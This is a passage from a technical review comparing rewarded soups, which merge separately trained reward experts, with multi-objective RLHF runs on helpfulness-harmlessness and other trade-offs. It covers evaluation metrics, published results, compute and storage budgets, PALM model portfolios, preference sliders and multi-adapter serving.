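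Mean utility depends very little on the middle of a nearly straight front. If a developer offered only the Beaver soups with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, and each user picked the better one, mean utility would be about 0.764. Offering all 11 soups, including those that balance the two rewards, would raise it only to 0.765. The average also depends on which preferences the developer tests. An even grid gives users who care about only one reward as much weight as users who want a balance, but real users' preferences may be distributed quite differently.

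Tchebyshev utility is more sensitive to missing compromises. Despite its name it is a loss, so lower is better:

maxᵢ μᵢ (rᵢ* − rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the model's score on reward i and rᵢ* is the best attainable score. The formula gives the largest weighted shortfall, which the last section used to choose λ. For a Beaver user with equal weights, the soups with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9 both have a loss of about 0.47. The best of the 11 soups has a loss of 0.31, so the missing compromises now affect the measurement.

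This measure is weak because it counts only the worst shortfall. With a weight of 0.5 and a best score of 1 on each reward, models scoring (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9) both have a loss of 0.2, even though the second is better. The measure should therefore be used alongside mean utility.

"Worst case" can also mean the worst-served user. Kim and colleagues compare the best available model with the best known one for each preference vector and report the largest gap. They can only test a sample of preferences, so the true largest gap may be larger.

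### Order, number and spacing

A user who asks for more harmlessness should get more of it, a property *Bone Soups* calls controllability. The paper scores it as the share of all pairs of preference vectors for which every reward changes in the same direction as its preference weight.

Ordinary soups scored 0.84 on helpfulness against harmlessness in those experiments. The 11 settings form 55 pairs, so about nine pairs were in the wrong order. All 11 soups were still on the front, so the models offered real trade-offs, but some of the settings were mislabelled. Sorting the models by their measured rewards would have fixed this without any training.

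With three rewards, the definition should ignore any reward that both preference vectors weight equally. Otherwise it requires the two models to have exactly equal scores on that reward, which almost never happens. On the grid of 66 vectors, 660 of the 2,145 pairs give some reward the same weight, so even an ideal system would score only about 0.69.

Controllability also doesn't measure how much the rewards change. On Beaver, helpfulness rises and safety falls with almost every increase in λ, so the score would be close to 1. But a user who moved λ from 0.7 to 0.9 would hardly notice a difference. A plot of each reward against λ makes this easy to see.

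The number of non-dominated models is simple to compute but easy to misread. All 11 models could be nearly identical and still be non-dominated, while random noise could make a useful model look slightly worse than its neighbour and drop out of the count. The count also means little without the number of models tested.

Two further measures describe the gaps between models. Sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbouring models, and spacing is the standard deviation of each model's distance to its nearest neighbour. Lower values are supposed to be better, but a short front can also produce them. For example, eleven evenly spaced models on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) have a sparsity of 0.02, but on a line half as long they would have a sparsity of 0.005.

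*Bone Soups* warns about this effect, and its results include an example. In the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, a method that puts the desired scores in the prompt had the lowest sparsity of the four methods tested, 0.07, but also by far the lowest hypervolume, 0.45, compared with 1.06 for ordinary soups.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rescales each front to run from 0 to 1 before measuring sparsity. This stops one reward's scale from dominating, but it also makes short and long fronts look equally long. For a soup, the range of each reward and the largest gap between neighbouring models are probably more useful to report.

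### Fronts with dents

Weighted sums can't select every model on a front. In the first section's example, model B scored (6, 6), model C scored (3, 8), and a fifth model scored (4.5, 6.5). The line between B and C passes through (4.5, 7), so the fifth model is below the line and no weighted sum selects it.

For a given μ, all points with the same utility lie on a straight line. As that line moves outwards, the last model it touches has the highest utility. The fifth model is never the last, because at any slope the line reaches B or C after passing it. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that if the whole front curves inwards, only the models at its two ends can have the highest utility. If no part of the front curves inwards, every model on it is the best choice for some μ.

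Matching the standard MORL runs does not establish that a soup covers the whole trade-off front. Each run aims to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, so even perfect training would not target models in a dent in the front, and the runs may leave gaps there. High mean utility does not establish full coverage either, because that measure also uses weighted sums.

Soups can still lie in a dented part of the front, because averaging weights does not maximise a weighted sum of rewards. The developer misses these models only when choosing λ by a weighted sum afterwards. The developer can instead keep every non-dominated soup and choose the one with the smallest Tchebyshev loss, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) recommends for reaching dented regions. Setting a minimum score for one reward also works.

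How much a dent matters depends on how the models are used. Sending half the prompts to B and half to C would average (4.5, 7), which beats the fifth model, so nobody needs the models in the dent if only the averages matter. But one careful answer probably serves someone with a risky question better than an even chance of a refusal or dangerous instructions.

### Outside judges, fluency and human raters

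Scores from the reward models used in training usually overstate quality, because training can exploit the reward models' errors. The developer then uses the same scores to choose checkpoints and λ, which again favours models that exploit those errors. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the reward models make similar mistakes on them.

Examples from Kong and colleagues show that small differences in the helpfulness reward can be unreliable. They asked two of their models which holiday destinations to avoid. The two answers begin with the same two sentences and end with similar advice about checking official warnings. They scored 0.64 and 0.50 on the helpfulness reward, but Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an outside judge, gave them 0.85 and 0.86. For three answers about firing a gun in a city, the reward ranged from 0.36 to 0.69, while the judge's scores ranged only from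 0.80 to 0.83. The judge's scores and the reward models' scores both show a large safety gap between refusing and giving criminal advice. This supports the broad shape of the Beaver front, but not fine distinctions in helpfulness.

An outside judge also makes errors. *Bone Soups* asked GPT-4 to rate two answers from 1 to 10 on one criterion and to try to avoid giving equal scores. This can lead to different scores for equally good answers. It is better to allow ties and to show each pair in both orders, since judges may favour the first or second answer. GPT-4 would also not be an independent judge of the models in *Personalized Soups*, because it helped make their training data.

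Fluency measures can catch damage from merging that a narrow reward misses. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a separate language model, and a sudden rise at some λ suggests that the merged model is producing nonsense. Repetitive text can have low perplexity, so counting repeated phrases is also useful. Average length and the share of replies cut off by the length limit are useful too, and take almost no computation.

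Asking human raters is the most direct way to test whether the trade-off matters to people, but neither *Bone Soups* nor Kong and colleagues did so. A simple study would show raters replies from two settings of λ, without saying which is which, and ask which reply is more helpful and which is safer. Distinguishing a 55% preference from chance takes about 400 independent comparisons, so the study should start with a few well-separated settings.

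### Common faults

| Sign on the plot | Likely fault | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Sagging curve: merged models fall below the line between the experts | The experts are too far apart to average well | Try earlier checkpoints of the experts |
| Bunched points: several models lie together, with a large jump elsewhere | Even steps in λ give uneven steps in behaviour | Test more values of λ inside the jump |
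| Reversed order: a reward falls as its expert's coefficient rises | Noise, or an expert that isn't the best model for its own reward | Add prompts, then relabel the settings by measured reward |
| Short front: the two ends are close together | The rewards are too similar, or an expert has learned little | Score both experts and the starting model on every reward |

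## Quality and cost against separate multi-objective training runs

Separate MORL runs are the natural standard for judging a soup, because each run trains directly on the weighted sum of rewards that a user wants. In published tests, soups nearly match these runs when the rewards are compatible but usually fall behind when the rewards conflict. Soups also need far fewer training runs, although comparing them with a dense grid of MORL runs exaggerates the reduction.

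### The 2023 comparison

Rame and colleagues used the same starting model, data, algorithm and settings for both methods, so only the reward differed between runs. Each hypervolume in this table is the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Task | Rewards | MORL weights tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, factual accuracy | Full range | MORL slightly ahead (0.340, soup 0.367) |
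| Reddit summaries | Completeness, factual accuracy | Full range | Soup slightly ahead (1.176, MORL 1.186) |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | Full range | Equal (0.140 each) |
| Technical answers, film reviews, assistant | Two general quality scores | Equal weights only | The soup's front passes through the MORL model |
| Image generation | Two models of aesthetic taste | Full range | Soup ahead |
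| Simulated running | Speed, speed with an effort penalty | Equal weights only | MORL slightly ahead |

The areas can't be compared between tasks because the rewards have different scales. The differences within each task are small, with MORL's area 7% smaller than the soup's on news and the soup's less than 1% smaller than MORL's on Reddit. No range across seeds is given, so chance could explain either result.

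A soup can beat models trained directly on the mixed reward. Rame and colleagues suspect this is because averaging also cancels out some of the random variation between training runs, as it does in an ordinary model soup. If so, a developer could get the same benefit with MORL by training two models for each weighting and averaging them, which would double the training compute.

The MORL runs also used the simplest form of the method. When two rewards conflict, their gradients pull the weights in opposite directions, and some training methods reduce this problem. Rame and colleagues tried one, gradient surgery, but could not get it to work in their experiments. The results therefore show that soups can match plain MORL, but other joint training methods may perform better.

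### Opposed rewards

In captioning, the comparison between the soup and MORL depended on which two metrics served as rewards. The soup did clearly better with BLEU4 and ROUGE, which are fairly similar. The two methods tied with BLEU1 and ROUGE, which are less similar. MORL did better with BLEU1 and METEOR, the outlier among the metrics.

Image generation followed the same pattern. The soup beat MORL on the two aesthetic rewards but fell behind once Rame and colleagues added the conflicting safety reward.

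A likely reason is that MORL can learn a compromise directly. During training, the mixed reward favours outputs that do reasonably well on both criteria. Neither expert was trained to produce such outputs. A model with the average of the two experts' weights may still produce them, but only if those averaged weights happen to work well.

For the image task, Rame and colleagues suggest combining the methods, but they don't report testing the combination. The developer first trains one model on all the rewards together, then trains each expert from that model and merges the experts. This takes N + 1 runs for N rewards. The experts would start from a good compromise and might not have to move as far apart.

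### Question answering

*Bone Soups* compares rewarded soups with MORL on long answers to ambiguous questions, using rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. With all three rewards, the MORL front dominates the soup's front. For pairs of rewards, the results favor the soup, as measured by hypervolume (higher is better).

| Rewards | Soup: hypervolume | Soup: models on the front | MORL: hypervolume | MORL: models on the front |
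|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and relevance | 0.28 | 11 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 11 | 0.61 | 3 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0.17 | 10 | 0.16 | 2 |

The soup has the higher hypervolume in every row, but it also has many more models. On the straight front from the last section, the best-placed pair of models would cover only 73% as much area as 11 evenly spaced models. In two of the three rows, a pair of MORL models covers about 95% as much as ten or eleven soups. This suggests that the individual MORL models are better than the soups near them, but it is not conclusive. If the front bulges outwards, two models near the bulge could cover most of the area without being better than the soups.

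Weak experts may have limited the soup, because PPO was less stable with a single reward. Training stopped when a run reached a KL limit. The accuracy-only run reached it sooner than most of the mixed-reward runs, and the mixed-reward models ended up more accurate. MORL may therefore have had an advantage before any merging.

### Results for 53 preferences

Kong and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, reporting the utility of a soup and a MORL model for each of 53 preference vectors on three tasks. The soup always uses λ = μ, and each MORL model is used only for the preference it was trained on.

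| Task | Preferences | MORL better | Mean utility, soup | Mean utility, MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions (Beaver) | 11 | 8 | 0.750 | 0.709 |
| Assistant | 21 | 19 | 0.701 | 0.746 |
| Summaries | 21 | 13 | 0.665 | 0.659 |

MORL does better for 40 of the 53 preferences, but the soup has the higher mean on two of the three tasks. This is because a few MORL models are much worse than the soup, while most are slightly or moderately better.

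The soup figures are averages over three seeds, while the MORL figures come from one run per preference. The tables allow a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs by chance. When a preference puts all its weight on one reward, both methods train on that reward alone with the same published settings, so merging cannot explain any difference in the results. Across the three tasks, the gap is less than 0.05 in seven of the eight such cases and 0.31 in the other, the failed safety run described in the last section. A difference of 0.02 for a single preference therefore means little, but a difference of 0.15 is probably real unless a run failed.

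#### Safety questions

The MORL run for μ = (0.1, 0.9), which weights helpfulness at 0.1 and safety at 0.9, also seems to have failed. Its utility is 0.49, while the soup's is 0.87. Solving for the underlying scores gives about 0.02 for helpfulness and 0.54 for safety, both lower than the soup's.

The MORL model trained jointly on both rewards with μ = (0.4, 0.6) is much safer than the soup with the same proportions and almost as helpful. Its published scores imply about 0.34 for helpfulness and 1.00 for safety, which would make it the safest model in the comparison. The soup scores 0.37 for helpfulness and 0.68 for safety.

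A user who cares only about safety would therefore be better off with the MORL model trained at (0.4, 0.6), which gives a utility of 1.00, than with the one trained for that user's own preference, which gives 0.65. If all users could choose freely among the 11 MORL models, mean utility would rise from 0.71 to about 0.82. Free choice among the 11 soups would raise their mean only to 0.765. The ranking of the methods on Beaver depends on whether users must take the model labelled with their own preference. Choosing by test scores slightly inflates both means, but probably not enough to explain the difference between them.

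MORL on this task needs 11 training runs, any of which could fail, but each failure spoils only one model, and a model trained with similar reward weights can often replace it. A soup needs only two runs, but a bad expert would affect every mixture that contains it.

#### The assistant

MORL's advantage is clearest on the assistant task. For a user who wants helpfulness and humour but gives harmlessness no weight, μ = (0, 0.6, 0.4), MORL scores 0.83 and the soup 0.68. The published figures imply that the MORL model is better on both helpfulness and humour. A better λ would not help the soup much. The next soup along, with 80% of the weight on the helpful expert, would score about 0.70 or 0.71 for this user.

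The size of MORL's lead depends on the pair of rewards. This table covers preferences that give weight to exactly two of the three rewards, four for each pair.

| Rewards | Lowest soup utility | Average MORL lead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and humour | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Harmlessness and humour hardly conflict here, since even the worst soup for this pair has almost the same utility as the harmless expert does for a user who cares only about harmlessness. MORL gains almost nothing over the soups on this pair, but it gains much more on the two pairs that include helpfulness, where the soups' utility drops sharply between the experts. This agrees with the 2023 results on similar and opposed rewards. For preferences that include all three rewards, MORL leads by 0.05 on average.

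Kong and colleagues argue that a gap to MORL remains on this task because combining frozen experts can produce only a restricted set of behaviours. This explanation fits the table, although they offer it for their own merging method rather than for ordinary soups.

#### Summaries

When the third reward has zero weight, the summary task almost repeats the 2023 experiment on Reddit, but with a newer base model and longer training. The two remaining rewards are summary quality (which Rame and colleagues call completeness) and factual accuracy.

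| Weight on quality | Weight on accuracy | Soup | MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Much of this difference, which seems to contradict the near tie of 2023, comes from setting λ = μ. The soup with 80% of the quality expert would give the user in the second row a utility of about 0.76 to 0.79, not 0.61. MORL would still be ahead in that row, but by much less. The 2023 hypervolumes do not have this problem because they measure the whole front without requiring any soup to match a particular μ.

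MORL also has some very poor results on this task. For a user who weights quality at 0.8 and the third reward at 0.2, the MORL model scores 0.46 and the soup 0.74. The MORL model trained on quality alone would score at least 0.80 for this user. As on Beaver, the best response to a bad run is to use another model from the collection.

The tables suggest that a fair comparison should let users of both methods choose any available model and repeat the training runs. Neither the 2023 experiments nor the newer ones do both.

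### A budget for three rewards

For the assistant task, Kong and colleagues report 5 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 504 for the 21 MORL runs, or 24 per run. Training each of the soup's experts also takes 24 GPU-hours.

| Plan | Reinforcement learning runs | GPU-hours | Adapters to store | Storage with adapters | Storage with full models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 3 | 77 | 3 | 14.6 GB | 42 GB |
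| Soup plus one jointly trained model | 4 | 101 | 4 | 14.8 GB | 56 GB |
| MORL in steps of 0.2 | 21 | 509 | 21 | 18.0 GB | 294 GB |

The soup needs 15% of the compute that MORL needs. It needs 16% for summaries and 22% for Beaver, which has only two rewards.

Saving storage is a weak reason to choose soups if the developer trains adapters. Each adapter takes 0.19 GB, so keeping all 21 MORL models takes about 3.4 GB more than keeping the three experts. The savings are substantial with full models.

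Soups and separate MORL runs take similar compute to evaluate, because a developer has to score the candidate models either way. At the rate Jeong and colleagues measured for their benchmarks, evaluating 21 models would take two or three GPU-hours, and a finer sweep of 66 soups would take seven to nine. Both amounts are small compared with the compute used for training. Trying another balance with a soup requires only merging and evaluation, while each additional MORL balance requires another 24 GPU-hours of training.

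Once a user has chosen a balance between rewards, serving a merged soup also takes about as much compute as serving a MORL model, because the two models are the same size.

A soup saves even more compute when the rewards change. If the developer found a fault in the humour reward, retraining the soup's one affected expert would take 24 GPU-hours, while retraining the 15 of 21 MORL models that gave that reward some weight would take 360. Adding a fourth reward would require one more expert for the soup, but would expand the MORL grid from 21 to 56 points. The 21 existing models could be kept, and training the other 35 would take 840 GPU-hours if each run still took 24.

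The training time saved by rewarded soups matters little when each run is short. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned each of their simulated runners in 20 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, eleven MORL runs would take less than four hours, so a developer might as well do them.

### How many MORL runs match two experts?

Counting runs on a grid assumes that a developer needs the whole grid. Rame and colleagues tried to measure, in four steps, how many runs MORL needs to serve users as well as a soup of two experts.

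1. Draw a user's preference μ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The user's utility is (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂.
2. For the soup, find the highest utility among 11 merged models, with λ = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.
3. For MORL with M runs, find the highest utility among M trained models. Average this over every possible way of choosing M of the 11 training weights.
4. Average both results over all users and subtract the MORL figure from the soup's.

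*Rewarded soups* found that MORL needs many more than two runs to match the soup. In this calculation, the soup always has 11 models to choose from, because merging takes almost no compute, while MORL has only as many as the developer has trained.

The third step understates what MORL can achieve because it averages over every choice of weights, including ones no sensible developer would make, such as using two runs for μ = 0.9 and μ = 1. The quadratic model can give a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, both rewards are equally steep, and MORL with weight μ produces the same model as a soup with λ = μ. A user with preference μ who receives the model at λ then loses (λ − μ)² compared with the best possible model. Averaging this loss over all users gives MORL's shortfall from the soup.

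| MORL runs | Shortfall, weights chosen at random | Shortfall, weights spread out | Weights used when spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | All |

Two well-placed runs do better than three random ones, and three well-placed runs do slightly better than five random ones. MORL needs all 11 runs to match the soup exactly, but with five runs, the average user would lose only 0.003, which is less than most tests could detect.

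In this example, MORL has no advantage in quality. When joint training finds better compromises, a few runs can be enough to beat the soup. On Beaver, the MORL models trained at (0.4, 0.6) and (1, 0) would on their own give a mean utility of about 0.82, compared with 0.765 for the best choice among all 11 soups. The soup also needs two training runs. But the developer would have had to know in advance which two weightings would work so well, and other runs on that task failed.

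### Covering every preference with a few trained models

Kim and colleagues address the problem of choosing the weightings. Their algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), was published in April 2026. It builds a small collection of models in which every user, whatever their preference vector, can find one that is nearly as good as a model trained for them. More exactly, if opt(μ) is the highest utility that training can achieve for preference μ, the collection must contain a model with a utility of at least

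(1 − ε) opt(μ) − δ

for every μ. The developer controls the allowed losses ε and δ. Utility here can include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, such as the KL penalty.

PALM lays out a grid of preference vectors, trains models only for those that the existing models do not serve well enough, and then removes redundant models.

The second stage saves most of the training. To skip a preference, the algorithm has to check that an existing model is close to the best possible one without training that best model. It can use the completed runs to compute an upper bound on opt(μ), the highest utility any model can reach at preference μ. Each fixed model's utility is linear in μ, and opt(μ) is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Between two preferences, opt(μ) therefore can't rise above the straight line joining its values at those two points.

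In the quadratic example, each expert gives a utility of 1 to the users it was trained for. A user who weights the two rewards equally can therefore get a utility of at most 1, but gets only 0.5 from either expert. Because this gap is large, the algorithm trains a model for equal weights, which scores 0.75 on both rewards.

For a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the ceiling is halfway between 1 and 0.75, or 0.875. The nearer expert and the new model both score 0.75 for this user, so the loss is at most 0.125, and no other user can lose more. Two more runs, at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), would reduce this maximum to 0.031, and another four would reduce it to 0.008. The developer can stop adding runs once the remaining loss is acceptable.

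Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the size of the collection. For d rewards, it is

d · (2 + (6/τ) ln(1/α))^(d − 1),

where τ sets the allowed proportional loss and α the allowed fixed loss. This shows that a finite collection is always enough, but the limit is far too high to help with planning. With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it is about 557 models for two rewards and 232,000 for three. Even then, the guarantee permits a proportional loss of up to 20%, plus a fixed loss. The actual collections were much smaller.

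| Task | Rewards | PALM's grid | Models obtained | Models kept | Ordinary grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and helpful answers | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Safety questions | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | 21 |
| HelpSteer (general answer quality) | 4 | 14,911 | 11 or 12 | 5 | 56 |

The last column gives the number of MORL runs on an evenly spaced grid, in steps of 0.1 for two rewards and 0.2 for more. On HelpSteer, PALM needed about 80% fewer runs than the 56 on that grid. Kim and colleagues emphasise a saving of 99.92%, but that is relative to PALM's own very fine grid, which nobody would have trained in full. With two rewards, PALM saved little training, and sometimes none.

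Only the first and last tasks required training a model for each preference. In the other two, the system mixed the predictions of existing models, so the 8 and 14 models needed no additional training. The numbers on those tasks might be different for trained models.

At the same final size, PALM's collections usually had a smaller worst-case loss than collections with evenly spaced or random weights. This comparison somewhat favours PALM, which trained extra models and kept the most useful ones, while the other methods trained only the models they kept. Kim and colleagues also replaced PALM's grid with an evenly spaced one of the same size, which led to a similar amount of training on average. The results generally became worse, so the placement of the weights seems to matter.

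HelpSteer has 19 rewards, many of them correlated. PALM built its collection of models from four of these rewards, and the collection covered preferences over all 19 with a moderate increase in worst-case loss. Using a subset of the rewards should also help a soup, since a developer could train four experts instead of 19.

Failed runs are a weakness of the method because the ceiling is valid only if each run finds the best model for its preference, or comes within a known distance of it. On Beaver, the safety-only MORL run reached 0.65 when 1.00 was possible. An algorithm that relied on this run would set its ceilings too low and might stop too early. The developer can catch such a failure by checking whether any other model in the collection scores higher on a preference than the model trained for it.

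### Is a dense grid necessary?

PALM's results show that a small change in preference may change the best policy a lot while hardly changing the user's utility. The 2023 argument for soups did not account for this. It relied on the claim that MORL needs a dense grid because the best policy can change so much.

For example, imaginary model A from the first section scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, while model B scores 6 on both. A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.59 should choose B, and one who gives it 0.61 should choose A. The models are very different, but the second user would lose only 0.05 in weighted score by receiving B. A developer who wants every user to have a good model can therefore leave wide gaps in the grid. A dense grid is necessary only if users care about exact behaviour beyond what the rewards measure, or want to move through the trade-off in small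 steps.

This reduces the compute advantage of soups. If the assistant task needed 14 training runs to find a good collection of six models, training would take 341 GPU-hours, a third less than the 509 for the full grid but still more than four times the soup's 77. For HelpSteer's four rewards, a soup would need four runs where PALM needed 11 or 12. Soups therefore keep an advantage of roughly three to five times, which the developer has to weigh against the better compromises that joint training often finds.

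A developer does not have to choose between the soup and MORL at the start, because the experts are also the corner models of a MORL grid. The developer can use PALM's ceiling to find where a jointly trained model might improve on the soup. In the assistant results of Kong and colleagues, with weights of 0.6 on harmlessness and 0.4 on humour, the utility ceiling is about 0.82 and the soup reaches 0.76. Joint training could therefore add at most about 0.06, and it added less than 0.01. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on humour, the ceiling is 0.94 and the soup reaches only 0.68, a gap of about 0.26. A MORL run there raised utility to 0.83, using another 24 GPU-hours.

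## Serving users who choose their own weighting

A soup saves the most training when one developer serves many people who want different models. Jang and colleagues tested this case in *Personalized Soups*, where each user states three preferences and gets a model merged to match them.

### Six experts for eight kinds of user

Jang and colleagues started from Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on public instruction datasets. They used PPO to train one expert for each of the six preferences: simple or PhD-level, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. To get training data for the reward model, they had Tulu-30B answer 10,000 prompts and GPT-4 label the answers.

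The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences. Its prompt stated the user's three preferences, and its training reward was the average of the three matching scores.

The test used 50 open-ended prompts. A judge compared two replies on each of the three preferences separately, and the reply that won on more preferences won the comparison. GPT-4 judged replies to every prompt for every combination, while 24 crowdworkers made 30 comparisons per combination.

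| Judge | Soup wins | Prompted model wins | Ties | Soup's win rate, ties dropped | Soup's win rate, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 174 | 154 | 72 | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| Crowdworkers | 67 | 86 | 87 | 43.8% | 46.0% |

Jang and colleagues exclude ties from their win rates, which hides that crowdworkers saw no overall winner 36% of the time. They also count "both are bad" as a tie, so in some ties neither model may have done what the user wanted.

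GPT-4 and the crowdworkers disagree overall about which method is better, but neither result is strong. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four for GPT-4's count and one time in eight for the crowdworkers'. These odds slightly overstate the evidence, because the same prompts recur across the combinations. The two judges also favoured the same method for six of the eight combinations, and the exceptions were both concise replies at PhD level. The methods are probably close, with a slight human preference for the prompted model.

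Both judges preferred the soup to the other four models: the original Tulu-7B, Tulu-7B with the preferences written in its prompt, a model trained by ordinary RLHF, and a model trained to imitate replies that GPT-4 had picked. Several of the published human percentages for these comparisons don't match the published counts, but the soup is ahead in both sets of figures.

The crowdworkers judged whether a reply fitted preferences that Jang and colleagues had assigned. Their judgments show that the soup follows requested preferences reasonably well, but not that anyone was happier with a model merged for their own tastes.

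### What happens to general quality

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which reply was better in general, without mentioning any preference. The model trained by ordinary RLHF did best, as expected, since it was trained for this. The soup and the prompted model lacked that improvement but were about as helpful as the original Tulu-7B. Writing the preferences in the prompt of an untrained model made it clearly less helpful.

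Their sample replies are less reassuring. In them, 16 merged models answer whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The model meant to be simple, concise and sassy denies that it is a fruit. Another invents a banana used to send love letters, which it calls a "banerella". The model meant to be informative and sarcastic writes two short sentences with no detectable sarcasm. A seven-billion-weight model from 2023 would make some of these mistakes without merging. But the main test scored only level, length and tone, so a reply could still win despite factual errors.

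### Adding preferences later

Jang and colleagues then added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. For the soup, they trained two new experts and kept the other six, but they retrained the prompted model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the soup in 59.1% of the comparisons that had a winner. They did not repeat the human comparison, and GPT-4 had favored the soup more than the crowdworkers did in the first test, so the true advantage may be smaller.

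"Rewarded soups" argues that the training a prompted model needs grows exponentially with the number of preferences, while the training a soup needs grows linearly. The prompted approach uses one model and the soup uses six, so the comparison depends on how much training the single model needs on each combination of preferences. The table gives the number of training prompts, assuming each expert gets 10,000.

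| Preferences | Combinations | Soup | One model, 10,000 prompts per combination | One model, 10,000 prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs | 8 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Three pairs and two extra styles | 16 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| Ten pairs | 1,024 | 200,000 | 10.2 million | 10,000 |

The exponential growth occurs only if the model must be trained about equally on every combination. A language model that has learned to be concise in some combinations and sarcastic in others can probably be both at once. Training on half the combinations and testing on the other half would test this, but Jang and colleagues trained on all of them.

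The stronger argument for the soup is that its experts are separate, so a developer can add a sassy one without changing the model for users who haven't asked for sassiness. The developer doesn't need to test that model again. Retraining a single model, by contrast, can change its behaviour for everyone.

*Personalized Soups* also does not test whether users can set their own weights. The merging formula would let a user ask for a reply that is mostly concise and only slightly friendly, but the experiments use only one fixed set of weights for each combination of preferences. Evidence about continuous weights has to come from the sweeps in earlier sections, such as the one on Beaver.

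### Sliders and presets

The obvious interface for a soup is a slider for each reward. Some evidence suggests that sliders give people finer control than describing what they want. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) reports that on-screen controls are stronger and better calibrated than prompts that state an intensity, such as a number from 0 to 10. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), the strength of a personality trait rises steadily with the setting. The first system adjusts token probabilities and the second adjusts the model's internal activity. Neither merges weights, so sliders for a soup would need to be tested separately.

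A slider that sets λ directly would work badly on Beaver, where nearly all the change happens between 0.3 and 0.6. A better slider would set the target result and look up the matching λ from the measurements. These estimates come from linear interpolation between the soups that Kong and colleagues measured.

| Helpfulness the user asks for | Coefficient of the helpful expert | Resulting safety |
|---|---|---|
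| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

Each step on this slider is equally noticeable, at least as measured by the reward model. The provider could also show the second score next to the slider, so users can see what they are giving up.

Presets are simpler for users, most of whom would rather choose between "brief" and "thorough" than set three numbers. The previous section's calculations suggest that a few well-chosen models can serve nearly everyone almost as well as a continuous range. The provider can also test every preset before release, which it couldn't do for every combination of three slider settings.

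### Running many soups at once

Once a user has a λ, the provider has to run that user's model. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of 62 papers, describes two ways to do this for many users: merging each adapter into its own copy of the base weights, or keeping the adapters separate. A merged copy can serve only one adapter. Separate adapters add some computation per token, but users with different adapters can share the same base model and the same batch (the group of requests that a GPU processes together).

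Here is how this works out for three experts on the seven-billion-weight model of Kong and colleagues.

| Method | GPU memory | Drawback | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge each preset in advance | 14 GB per preset | Users on different presets can't share a batch | A few popular presets |
| Merge when a user arrives | 14 GB per active balance | A delay at the start | One person on their own machine |
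| Keep the adapters separate | 14.6 GB for all balances | Slower generation | Many users with their own settings |

A rank-64 adapter adds only about 2% to the multiplications for one of the model's large matrices, but *EpiLoRA* (2026) reports that such an adapter makes Qwen3-8B 16% slower when a popular serving program runs one request at a time with default settings. The slowdown is 26% when the base model uses 8-bit numbers and 43% when it uses 4-bit numbers, because lower precision speeds up only the base model. A soup with three adapters would presumably be slowed more, unless the software combines them well.

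Combining adapters should be easier for a soup than for most multi-adapter services. Those services usually have a different adapter for each customer, and the server has to fetch the right one for every request. A soup's users all need the same few adapters in different proportions, so the server can run those adapters once for the whole batch and multiply their outputs by each user's coefficients. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) uses the same idea to combine adapters afresh for each request, changing only their scaling factors to avoid recomputing merged weights.

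A provider whose software accepts only one adapter per request can still serve an exact soup. Since

λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + λ₃B₃A₃

is the product of one wide matrix (the three B's side by side, each multiplied by its λ) and one tall matrix (the three A's stacked), it has the form of a single adapter. Three rank-64 experts give an adapter of rank 192.

Merging adapters when a request arrives can be slow. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) measured a commercial image generator, where loading one adapter took 4.4 seconds on average. Requests took 23.6 seconds without an adapter and 39.2 seconds with one. A few extra seconds may be acceptable for an image but would annoy someone waiting for a chat reply. In the same records, only 1.6% of requests combined several adapters, while 20.7% used one and the rest used none. Image adapters mostly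 aren't reward experts, so these figures are only weak evidence of how many people would use a good slider, but a provider shouldn't assume that many users will want to mix their own model.

### Learning the weights from choices

Few people know whether they want a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 on harmlessness, but they can usually say which of two replies they prefer. The provider can estimate the weight from those choices.

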